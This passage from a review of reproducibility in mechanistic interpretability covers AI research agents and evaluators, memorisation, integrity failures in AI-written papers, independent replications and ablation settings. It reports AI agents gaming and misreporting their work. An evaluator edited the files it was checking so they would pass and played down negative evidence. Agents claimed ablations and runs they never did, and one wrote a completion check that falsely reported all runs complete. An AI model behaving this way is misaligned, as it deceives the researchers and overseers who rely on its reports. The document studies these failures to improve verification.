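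The fourth gap is in a repository on how language models track what characters in a story believe. One notebook, which contains experiments on a causal model, does not open because its file lacks closing brackets. Someone who knows the format could probably repair it in minutes, and the fault has no bearing on the science, but on a pass-or-fail checklist it counts as much as a wrong result.

Only the acronym case required a rerun. A reviewer could have caught the other three by reading the agent's recorded output, comparing the paper with the list of files, or trying to open the notebook.

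In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan described a research agent working on an IOI-style problem whose validation step never ran the network. The step checked only whether each component was on the list the agent had been given, a fault that a reviewer can find only by reading the code. Other agents claimed ablation studies that did not appear in their code. In one open-ended study, on how a model handles unanswerable questions, the validation did run, but its result counted against the claim because ablating the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components.

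Reading the code can also show that a criticism of an agent is unfounded. In a study of uncertainty, the human judge criticised the agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without a reason. MechEvalAgent found that the code switched models only if the first one failed to load. In a study of multilingual instructions, however, the human judge found the error. The agent had reported a neuron's support value of +0.13 as if it covered the whole task, but the value came from translation alone.

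### How far to trust the evaluator

MechEvalAgent agreed with the human judges on 86.4% of items for the AI replications and on 80.5% for each of the other two groups. Two evaluators who each passed three quarters of the items at random would agree on about 62% of them, so the agreement is well above chance but less impressive than the raw percentages suggest.

Three of the paper's authors served as judges, with one judge per output, so the evaluator's agreement with the judges cannot be compared with the agreement between two people. The judges also used MechEvalAgent's own checklist, so the comparison tests whether MechEvalAgent applies the checklist as its designers would, but not whether the checklist identifies bad research.

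Bai and colleagues also tested two restricted versions, one that saw only the final report and one that could read the code but not run it. Agreement with the judges fell to about 45%, below the 62% expected by chance. The restricted versions failed many outputs that the judges had passed, especially on replication and generalisability. This is expected because an evaluator that cannot run code cannot confirm that a result replicates, and the checklist has no option for "unknown". The low agreement shows that reading alone is not enough to judge these items. It is not evidence about the coherence items, which Bai and colleagues left out of this test because their full system does not run code for them either.

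In early runs, the evaluator also sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, which its instructions forbade, and sometimes played down negative evidence. Stricter instructions nearly stopped this, but the evaluator still occasionally changed code it should have copied exactly, or ran single functions instead of all the code. Bai and colleagues describe a general reluctance to give negative verdicts, which is a reason to keep the three-run rule even though it inflates the totals. Tan admitted in the talk that the team does not know how to evaluate the evaluator.

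### When an agent already knows the answer

An AI agent asked to replicate a famous result may have been trained on text that describes it. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, using an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. For each of six published circuit analyses, they gave the agent the circuit's components and 20 prompts. The agent had to work out what each component does, using activation patching and other standard tools. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones.

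The agent came fairly close to the human researchers, as did a simpler system in which the same model received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one pass. The agent called its tools 6,382 times over the whole study, but the extra work did not consistently improve the score.

Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude to describe the IOI circuit without any experiments. It listed individual heads by layer and number and gave the role of each class, although it put one head in two classes. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of prior exposure to the circuit. For a different task, tracking which object is in which box, Claude did not recall the paper but guessed an algorithm much like the published one.

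None of this was obvious from the agent's ordinary work. It did not mention that it recognised the IOI task, most of its explanations did not use the paper's vocabulary, and its answers contained mistakes. A reviewer who checked only for copied terms or a suspiciously perfect score would have missed the problem.

To find out whether the agent used its evidence at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones:

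$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original result} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}$$

Accuracy on the IOI task hardly changed at lower values of $\alpha$ but dropped substantially above 0.7. The authors conclude that memory alone cannot explain the agent's performance. That is a fair reading, but memory may still contribute. It might help a model recover the pattern from noisy data, while heavily corrupted data might lead the model to abandon an answer it remembers.

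The ten AI replications in the study by Bai and colleagues are weaker evidence because the model may have learned the answers in training. All ten tasks had documented solutions, and three (IOI, acronyms and a task on comparing years) are also among the tasks that Haklay and colleagues used. MechEvalAgent can withhold the research agent's report from the model that reruns the study, but it cannot remove what that model learned from a published paper in training. It checks for reliance on memorised information, but the IOI example shows that such reliance can be hard to detect. A replication by an AI agent is stronger evidence when the agent works on a question, or at least a network, with no published answer.

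The published answer may also be wrong. An earlier study had labelled one attention head in the language model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Scoring the agent against the published label would count its reasonable doubt as an error.

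Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the network's output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. The test scores groupings from −1 to 1. For the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, the human researchers' grouping scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groupings averaged −0.28. The score measures whether heads belong together, but not whether the agent correctly described their shared job. Haklay and colleagues present the test only as a proof of concept.

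### Whether AI-written reports match the logged work

More recent evidence on AI-written papers comes from other sciences, so it shows what to look for in interpretability research but not how often it happens there. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine AI agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and a research direction from one of its authors. They had to submit a paper, their code and their run logs.

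Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed an integrity check. In 90 the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work it had not done. One failed item failed the whole submission, so some failures may be small. But six of the agents still had no passing submission when Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the items.

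GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6, Claude Opus 5.5 on 4 and the other six agents on none. Failure rates for AI-written research therefore depend heavily on the model, and the rates Bai and colleagues measured may not hold for newer models.

One of the logged cases resembles the empty validation step that Tan described. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a completion check that took the list of experiments from the same script, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete when four planned runs had never started. A reviewer would have had to compare the check with the original plan to notice the missing runs.

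False claims can also appear in sections that reviewers seldom check. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes AI-written papers that reported secondary experiments the agent never ran, even though its instructions forbade invented results. These experiments were typically in the ablation and analysis sections, and nothing in the main results indicated a problem. In interpretability papers, ablations are often the main evidence for a causal claim.

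Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced 211 reported results in 18 of the submissions that Lee and colleagues had collected back to the agents' files. Of these, 158 came from the right source and 53 did not. For 47 of the 53, the number appeared in the files but belonged to something else, such as another experiment or a different metric. In one case, the agent had reported the baseline's score as that of the proposed method. The remaining six of the 53 did not appear in the files.

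Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that agents mostly attach real numbers to the wrong result and seldom invent them. Their own control makes this less certain. When they altered reported numbers slightly to make each one wrong, 88% still matched something in the files. The agents' numbers matched at nearly the same rate, 47 of 53 (89%), which is about what one would expect if the agents had made them up. Some individual cases do look like real results in the wrong place, but the overall split is consistent with either explanation. The control does show that searching the logs for a reported number is a poor test, because the search nearly always finds a match.

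They therefore built a stricter checker, which also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the file. It certified 85 results, of which 78 were correct according to the human labels. But it misses many correct matches, since 57% of the uncertified results in one sample and 72% in another also came from the right source. A reviewer who cannot trace a number therefore has a reason to ask the authors about it, but no evidence yet that it is wrong.

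Automated verdicts on a whole paper also depend on the judge. Lee and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, which graded its own papers along with the rest. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions, using the same checklist in a different software setup. It passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge had passed 6. Both judges found the fewest faults in the papers by OpenAI's agents, so GPT-6 Astra's lead probably doesn't come only from favouring its own work. Nobody has compared the disputed verdicts with a human expert's, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate.

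Another approach is to prevent mismatches during the research. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, describe a research system that specifies in advance which implementation, comparisons and files each stage must produce. They audited its output for claims that did not match the cited sources, the code or the experiments, and found mismatch rates of 3.6% to 16.7%. Three other systems did worse in every comparison. The team audited its own system, on tasks outside interpretability, so the advantage still needs an independent test.

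## Repeating studies independently

Rerunning released code, by hand or with an AI agent, can confirm that the code produces the reported numbers, but it also repeats any mistakes in the code. Other researchers can expose such mistakes by replicating the study. If their results differ, they still have to find out whether the original was wrong or they did something different. In one dispute, it took a third paper to settle this question, even though the network was small enough to test on every possible input.

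### Three accounts of one small network

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to take two permutations of five items and output their combination, then tried to work out how the networks do it. A permutation is a way of rearranging the items, and carrying out one after another always gives the same result as some single permutation. The 120 permutations, with this rule for combining them, form the group $S_5$.

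Their answer relies on representations, which assign a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined member. In clock arithmetic, for example, each number can stand for a rotation, and adding two numbers means rotating twice. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network combines permutations $a$ and $b$ in three steps:

1. The input weights look up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
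2. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives $\rho(ab)$.
3. For each possible answer $c$, the output weights compute the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$. If $c$ is correct, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

In their main network, the output scores correlated with the traces predicted by two representations (0.767 and 0.509) and by no others. These two explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores.

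In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the study with the same task and architecture. They trained 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on $S_6$. When they looked at the raw values entering each neuron, they noticed that nearly every neuron received only a few distinct ones.

They give an example of a neuron that tests whether two permutations together move the item in fifth place to first place. The first permutation moves the fifth item to some place $k$, and the second fills first place with the item from some place $m$. The fifth item ends up first only if $k$ and $m$ are the same. The neuron adds two numbers, one for each permutation:

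| Place | Number if the first permutation moves the fifth item here | Number if the second permutation fills first place from here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

The sum is zero exactly when the places match, so a nonzero sum rules out every permutation that moves the fifth item to first place. The permutations that move the fifth item to the same place form a set called a coset. There are 25 such questions, one for each pair of starting place and destination, and together their answers identify the permutation.

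These neurons use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A single neuron therefore cannot distinguish a negative sum from a match, so the network needs other neurons to tell them apart. Stander and colleagues tested this by replacing ReLU with the absolute value, so that negative sums also give a positive output. Accuracy remained perfect, and the loss (the error that training minimises) fell from $1.97 \times 10^{-6}$ to $3.69 \times 10^{-13}$. One would expect this if the hidden layer checks for zeros, but the matrix account does not predict it.

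They also went through the four lines of evidence for the matrix account.

| Evidence in the first study | Result of the replication |
|---|---|
| Output scores correlate with the predicted traces | Found, but counting shared cosets gives the same correlation |
| Input and output weights store the matrices | Found only for the simplest representation, which assigns +1 or −1 |
| The hidden layer multiplies the matrices | Found only for the same simple representation |
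| Ablating the relevant parts harms performance | Similar result, with somewhat different ablations |

The two teams were in contact. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions, and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

### How the third study reconciled them

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained another 100 networks on $S_5$ and worked out exactly which combinations of matrix entries each neuron uses. They are a different team from the Wu and colleagues who defended DAS.

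The main representation of $S_5$ can be pictured as five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, which each permutation shuffles in the same way as it shuffles the five items. Wu and colleagues call such a set of vectors a ρ-set. They found that the neurons come in groups, with at least one neuron for every pair of vectors in the set, and that all the neurons in a group share one further vector, $\mathbf{a}$. The neuron in the table fits this pattern if 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 are the five values that $\mathbf{a}$ supplies. It then computes

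$$\max(0,\; a_m - a_k),$$

and its output weights lower the score of every answer that moves the fifth item to first place.

This is enough to explain why the network gets the right answer. Each possible answer places five items, and each placement has its own neuron. For the correct answer, $k$ and $m$ match for all five placements, so none of these neurons is active and nothing lowers the score. For a wrong answer, at least two placements are wrong, and their differences $a_m - a_k$ are not zero. The five differences add to zero because each value of $\mathbf{a}$ is added once and subtracted once. At least one difference must therefore be positive, and its neuron lowers the wrong answer's score.

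Both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly. Chughtai and colleagues observed that a neuron's values come from a single representation, and Stander and colleagues observed that they are constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights have both properties exactly when they come from a ρ-set. Neither earlier team had fully explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues did not say how ReLU neurons could multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues did not specify the values a neuron takes when the places don't match, or mention the network's bias terms.

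The new account also explains why networks in the first study learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the common representation and 10 for the rare one, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by trying to turn them into proofs of the networks' accuracy. They built an idealised network from each explanation, calculated the margin by which its correct answer outscores the others, and bounded how far the real network could differ from it. Where the margin is larger than that bound, the real network must also be correct. A good explanation should make the proof quicker than trying all 14,400 inputs.

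| Method | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Cosets | 0% | – |

The ρ-set average combines a guarantee close to 100% for about half the networks with zero for the rest. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many did not fit their account, for example because the neurons did not all share the same $\mathbf{a}$. They claim to understand only about half of the networks, although all the networks have both properties that the earlier teams reported. The zero for cosets is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, a bound can fail if the proof is too cautious.

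They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset explanation cannot hold, and the results went in the same direction. The original results are therefore only weak evidence for the coset explanation, although different results could have refuted it.

Lan and colleagues attribute this dispute to inconsistent methods and use it as their main argument for a system of continuous auditing. However, the experiments were nearly identical, and all three teams released their code. The first two teams differed mainly in how they analysed the weights, one through representations and the other through the raw values, so fuller reporting of settings would not have resolved the disagreement.

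### Repeating Anthropic's feature study on Llama

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) that SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet produce interpretable features that can steer the model. Because outsiders cannot inspect Claude's activations, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated the main demonstrations on Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They used Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs with 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers. Another language model, o4-mini, labeled the features.

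Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic results. One feature in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. They wrote sentences at four levels of relevance to coffee, following Anthropic's scale, and activation rose with each level. When they strengthened the feature, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Weakening it removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts. Steering worked best in the middle layers, caused chaotic output in early layers and had little effect in late ones.

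Other features behaved less well:

- A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". Suppressing it in a sentence about a funeral made the model write "casket" instead.
- A feature labelled as concerning hazards and influential experiences was also active for photographic exposure.
- A feature for drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison".
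- A feature labelled as concerning climate change was active on 96.67% of all tokens.

Ronge and colleagues also compared five coffee features from the same layer. They wrote a list of ten words or phrases to match each feature's label and measured how active all five features were on each list. The intended feature was the most active on only two of the five lists. The labels were therefore a poor guide for choosing a feature, though the researchers had picked the words themselves.

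The effect of steering depended on its strength in unexpected ways. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1, and to tennis only at strength 2. A feature about coffee and health produced coffee at strength 5, but tea followed by coffee at strengths 6 and 8.

These last examples are weak evidence, because each appears to be a single sample. Ronge and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, at which the model chooses its words partly at random, and they kept one seed throughout. A small change in the probabilities can then produce a different sport by chance. Repeating each prompt with many seeds would show whether the detour through soccer is real.

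Some failures may also be due to the tools. Anthropic's largest SAE had about 34 million features, roughly a thousand times as many as each Llama SAE. Anthropic found that one San Francisco feature in its smallest SAE became eleven in its largest, so a larger SAE for Llama might separate photographic exposure from exposure to hazards. Ronge and colleagues recognise that a mismatch could come from the feature, its label or the steering. They say their examples are not properly representative, so the study shows that such failures are easy to find but doesn't measure how common they are.

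In the original study, Templeton and colleagues reported "dead" features, which were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. According to Ronge and colleagues, the study did not mention features that are active almost everywhere. Its published demonstrations also did not show what share of the features behave as well as the best ones. A later Anthropic study varied the steering strength and measured whether the model still did well on a general knowledge test. Ronge and colleagues point out that a feature with no effect at all would pass this check.

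The replication would be difficult to repeat exactly. Its appendix lists the model, seed, temperature and output length, but the paper describes steering in two different ways. In the main text, the feature's normal output is multiplied by the coefficient and added to the activations, which would do nothing wherever the feature is inactive. In the appendix, the coefficient multiplies the feature's direction, which would change the activations everywhere. Anthropic used a third scale and set features to multiples of their highest recorded activation, so a strength of 5 is not equivalent in the two studies. The replication paper also gives one of the five coffee features two different numbers, 17305 and 17350.

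### When the original model is closed

Researchers without access to a model's activations have few ways to check claims about those activations. They can send prompts through the public interface, which tests behaviour but not the mechanism behind it, or ask the company to run a further test. They can also train an open model to have the property under study, as researchers did in 2025 with Llama 3.3 70B for Anthropic's auditing game, an exercise in uncovering a model's hidden objective. Repeating the analysis on an existing open model, as Ronge and colleagues did, usually takes the fewest resources.

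A test on a different model bears on the original finding only if the two models are alike in the relevant respect. Ronge and colleagues state that they assume a weak form of universality, the idea that models trained on similar tasks develop similar features. As with the IOI circuit and GPT-2 medium, a failure to replicate on Llama does not refute a claim made only about Claude, because the two models differ in size, training data and later fine-tuning. It counts against a claim about large language models in general only if the experiment could have detected the mechanism. A success supports the general claim but does not establish anything about Claude.

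Replications of Anthropic's 2025 work on introspection show how hard it is to repeat a study independently. In the original experiment, researchers added a direction representing a concept to the model's activations, then asked whether the model noticed an injected "thought" and what it was about. In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025) ran Anthropic's procedure on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The model named the injected concept 20% of the time, the same rate Anthropic reported, but its performance fell sharply on closely related tasks, such as choosing the concept from a list.

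The forum post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a null result on a model about fifty times larger from the same family. It concludes that introspection is not a general property of large fine-tuned models. It suggests that Claude's introspection may come from how Anthropic trains its assistant character, but notes that the null result does not prove this. The success on the small Llama model makes this explanation less likely, unless the two experiments measured different things.

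The same post describes another team that measured small shifts in the model's logits instead of requiring the model to name the concept in its answer. That team found signs of introspection in a Qwen model and, with a single seed, in Llama 3.3 70B. Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on whether they use a strict score or a sensitive one.

Other replicators obtained the effect but explained it differently. *Introspection or confusion* reports that small open models reproduce it easily, and attributes it to noise from the steering. *Introspection or entropy* directly tests this kind of explanation. Its author injected one concept, such as oceans, and asked the model whether it detected another, such as masquerades. The model said yes about equally often whether or not the question named the injected concept. This is evidence against the model recognising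 what was injected, though it might still notice that something had changed.

In the discussion under *Introspection or entropy*, a researcher from a team with a positive result objected that the post described a different experiment, because the steering stayed on while the model wrote its answer. Steering that stays on can change the answer directly, whether or not the model has noticed anything. Anyone comparing these replications needs to know when the steering was switched off, which a description such as "we injected the concept" leaves out.

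Together, the replications support the claim that open models sometimes report an injected concept, but the cause remains uncertain. None tests Claude, but they identify controls that Anthropic could run on its own models, such as asking about the wrong concept.

### A programme for replications

Most of these replications were separate efforts, and several appeared only as forum posts. Second Look Research has tried to make the work more regular. According to Lan and colleagues, it aims to publish open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety research in one place. In summer 2026 it ran a fellowship at the University of Chicago through a research group called XLab. Roe says the fellows' task was to replicate "load-bearing" AI safety papers, meaning papers that other work depends on.

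When the fellows tried to repeat published experiments, they found that some codebases were incomplete, some used different parameters from the paper, and some were not public. Mismatched parameters are particularly awkward because a replicator who follows the paper and one who follows the code can get different results without either making a mistake. Second Look Research has not said how many papers had each problem, so its experience does not give a failure rate.

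One of the fellowship's interpretability projects reproduced all three core claims of *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, by Stevinson and colleagues. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. The paper links this overlap to adversarial attacks, small changes to an input that make a network fail. Another project examined whether models can control their internal states when asked to. Much of the remaining work covered other areas of AI safety, such as whether a model's written reasoning can be monitored.

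Second Look Research now plans to rerun its replicated experiments whenever an important new model comes out. It wants to begin with one part-time undergraduate and a small computing budget. It expects the reruns to cost between $0 and $5,000 per paper, with occasional exceptions, once it has working code. The first replication takes more work, and the group found that writing up the results could take longer than the engineering.

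A new model used to rerun a study may have been trained on the original paper, which is also a problem for replications by AI agents. Researchers discussing the plan gave the example of a well-known test scenario that newer models now treat with suspicion. A changed result on that test may reflect the model's familiarity with it. Private versions of the test would help but would take work to build.

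For interpretability, access is a tighter limit than cost, because only the company itself can rerun an experiment on a closed model's activations.

### When another model shows the same finding

Even with full access, a replicator on a new model has to decide what counts as a match. The location of a component is usually a poor guide. The heads within a layer of a transformer have no natural order, so there is no reason for the third head of one network to do the same job as the third head of another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, suggests five ways in which a mechanism might correspond across models:

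| Kind of match | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Functional | Whether some component does the same job |
| Positional | Whether it sits in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Developmental | Whether it appears at a similar point in training |
| Relational | Whether it interacts with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | Whether it occupies a similar region of the space of weights or activations |

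Trott treats the functional match as the minimum requirement. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help predict that the token that followed it will come next, meet four of the five criteria. They do the same job in models of different sizes, appear at similar points in training, depend on heads that attend to the previous token, and tend to occur at similar relative depths.

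Trott tested two of the criteria on these previous-token heads. For a head $h$ and a sentence of $n$ tokens, the score is the average share of attention that each token gives to the one before it:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$$

Trott computed this score on ten English stories for Pythia models of four sizes, with nine seeds for each size and 16 checkpoints from each training run. The highest-scoring heads developed at nearly the same time in all the models, after about 1,000 training steps or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based on training time explained 95% of the variation in the highest scores. Larger models developed these heads somewhat earlier and reached higher scores. The heads' positions were much less consistent, especially between models of different sizes.

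A replication that looked for the head in its original layer could therefore fail even though the new model has a head that behaves the same way. But the models in this test shared their training data and differed only in size and seed, so models from different companies may match less well. Trott also measured only where the heads attend. As Trott notes, this does not establish what a head does, and showing that the rest of the network relies on it would require an ablation.

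Chughtai and colleagues drew a similar distinction for the group networks. Strong universality means that all similarly trained networks learn the same features and circuits, while weak universality means that they follow common principles but implement them in different ways. The researchers found evidence only for the weak form, because which representations the networks learned, how many they learned and in what order all changed with the seed or the settings. A replicator who expected the same representations would have reported a failure, while one who expected only representations of some kind would have reported a success.

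A matching label is not enough to show that two studies have found the same feature. Ronge and colleagues found three features in Llama, in layers 6, 19 and 29, all labelled "references to coffee". The three features responded differently to the same text and had different effects when used for steering. Finding a "coffee feature" in a second model is therefore weak evidence that it matches one in the first, until someone has compared when the two features are active and what happens when each is changed.

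## How unreported settings change a circuit

Two teams can study the same task in the same network and report different circuits, or give the same circuit different scores. Sometimes the cause is a setting that neither team reported. Unreported settings affect faithfulness scores in particular.

### What the faithfulness formula leaves open

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give the formula as

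$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

Here $F$ is a score for the behaviour, such as the logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the full network and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything ablated. A circuit gets 1 if it matches the full network and 0 if it matches the ablated network. The result can also exceed 1 or fall below 0.

The value of $F(\varnothing)$ depends on what replaces the ablated activations. Rai and colleagues use activations from a counterfactual prompt, which has a different correct answer, and $F$ compares the two answers. The ablated network should then favour the wrong answer, making $F(\varnothing)$ negative. In the IOI study, the full network scored 3.56 and the circuit 3.10, which is 87% if $F(\varnothing)$ is zero. If the ablated network favoured the wrong name as strongly as the full network favours the right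 one, $F(\varnothing)$ would be −3.56, and the same scores would give 94%. A circuit that favoured neither name would get 0% with the first baseline and 50% with the second.

Wang and colleagues defined faithfulness differently, as the distance $|F(M) - F(C)|$, so a lower value is better. They report a score of 0.1 for a simpler circuit without the backup heads. That circuit keeps about 97% of the behaviour if 0.1 is in logits, or 90% if it is a fraction of $F(M)$, and both are above 87%. A reader used to the ratio would mistake the score for a failure. Wang and colleagues preferred the larger circuit because the simpler one did worse on their completeness tests.

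The order of averaging matters too. The numbers below are invented for illustration, with $F(\varnothing)$ set to zero.

| | Full network | Circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2 | 137.5% |

Dividing the average scores, 2 by 2.25, gives 89%. Averaging the two ratios gives 137.5%. If $F$ is the logit difference, the circuit gives the right name a higher logit on both prompts, so a researcher who measured accuracy would report 100%. All three figures describe the same circuit on the same data, and none shows that the circuit is too weak on one prompt and too strong on the other.

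Researchers also choose which parts of the network never to ablate. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs intact, so their 87% measures the 26 heads working with every MLP. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) similarly counts the embedding and the first layer's features as part of its SAE feature circuits, even if their effects fall below the threshold for inclusion. One circuit in a small Pythia model scored 3.48, meaning it showed the behaviour about three and a half times as strongly as the full network, while two circuits in a Gemma model scored only 0.07 and 0.23. Lowering the threshold generally moved the scores towards 1, but slowly, and sometimes moved them away from it.

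### The IOI circuit under other settings

Wang and colleagues kept each head of the circuit only at particular token positions. The 26 heads are 18% of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, but at those positions they make up only 1.1% of the combinations of head and position. Someone who rebuilt the circuit from the list of heads alone would be testing a much larger part of the network.

Zhang and Nanda examined several such choices in *Towards best practices of activation patching in language models* (2024), aiming to recommend good practice. According to Miller and colleagues, they compared random noise with activations from another prompt, patching one layer with patching several, and logit difference with probability as the metric. Replacing activations with noise or zeros can put a network into a state far from any it reaches on ordinary text.

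Miller and colleagues tried a larger set of changes on the published IOI circuit:

| Setting | Original choice | Alternative | Score with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to ablate | Whole heads | Single connections | Much higher |
| Replacement value | Average over corrupted prompts | Activation from one corrupted prompt | Lower, but not significantly so for connections |
| Token positions | Those named in the circuit | No distinction between positions | Lower |
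| Order of averaging | Average first, then divide | Divide first, then average | Much higher |

The change to ablating single connections is the most problematic for the original result. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of heads with specific connections between them, so ablating connections at the stated positions is the closest test of their hypothesis. The median score on that test was well over 100%, so the connections outside the circuit must have been lowering the logit difference on balance.

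Scores also varied between prompts when the settings stayed fixed. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. These outliers arise when the full network has almost no preference on a prompt, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. They help explain why dividing first gives a higher average.

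These differences affect which circuit researchers find as well as how they score it. Miller and colleagues showed this on Tracr models, tiny transformers compiled from a program instead of trained, so the correct circuit is known. One model computes the share of characters so far that are "x". A connection from its input to an attention head carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Researchers who replace the activation with one from another prompt therefore change nothing and leave the connection out of the circuit. If they replace it with zeros, they erase the positions and so include the connection.

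In an earlier study, Conmy and colleagues (2023) tested three automatic search methods against a reference circuit defined by setting activations to zero, but the methods replaced activations with ones from other prompts. All three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the search and the reference circuit, and applied every method to individual connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

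The choice of ablation partly determines what a circuit test measures. Replacing a component's output with zeros removes everything it contributes, so an IOI circuit tested this way must include whatever makes the network output a name at all. Replacing the output with its average over similar prompts preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Scores from the two methods can differ without either being wrong, provided the papers state which ablation they used.

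### Searching again with other data or settings

Miller and colleagues mostly kept the circuit fixed and changed the test. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) instead repeated the circuit search, using three tasks (IOI, subject-verb agreement, and choosing a year later than a given one) and three models (GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2).

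Patching every connection separately takes too long in all but small models, so researchers can search with edge attribution patching (EAP) instead. It estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the original and the corrupted prompt. Researchers then average each connection's score over the prompts and keep the highest-scoring connections.

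Méloux and colleagues compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical circuits. They tested how much the choice of prompts matters by drawing 100 new datasets from the original one, allowing repeats, and searching for a circuit again on each. They also tried paraphrased prompts and new datasets of the same general kind. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full network's.

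| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the same dataset | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their connections. Circuits in the Llama models varied more than those in GPT-2 small, and fine-tuning Llama to follow instructions made little difference.

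Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are more sensitive to sampling noise than to changes in wording. This is surprising, because new prompts should disturb a circuit at least as much as resampling the old ones does. The rows also cover different tasks. The last row omits the subject-verb task because the team did not paraphrase its prompts. That task had circuit errors of 73 to 76% in the instruction-tuned Llama model, so omitting it probably makes the last row look better.

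The effect of the search settings is clearest on the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama. Seven combinations of settings gave seven circuits, which Méloux and colleagues compared with the most typical one, a circuit of 28 connections. The number of shared connections below is calculated from the circuit sizes and the Jaccard index.

| Search method | How scores are combined | Replacement value | Connections | Shared with typical circuit | Jaccard index | Circuit error |
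|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Average | 28 | 28 | 1.000 | 19% |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 16 | 16 | 0.571 | 20% |
| Gradient at two points | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 16 | 13 | 0.419 | 20% |
| EAP | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 23 | 15 | 0.417 | 20% |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Average by position | 33 | 14 | 0.298 | 41% |
| EAP-IG, activations | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 17 | 4 | 0.098 | 20% |
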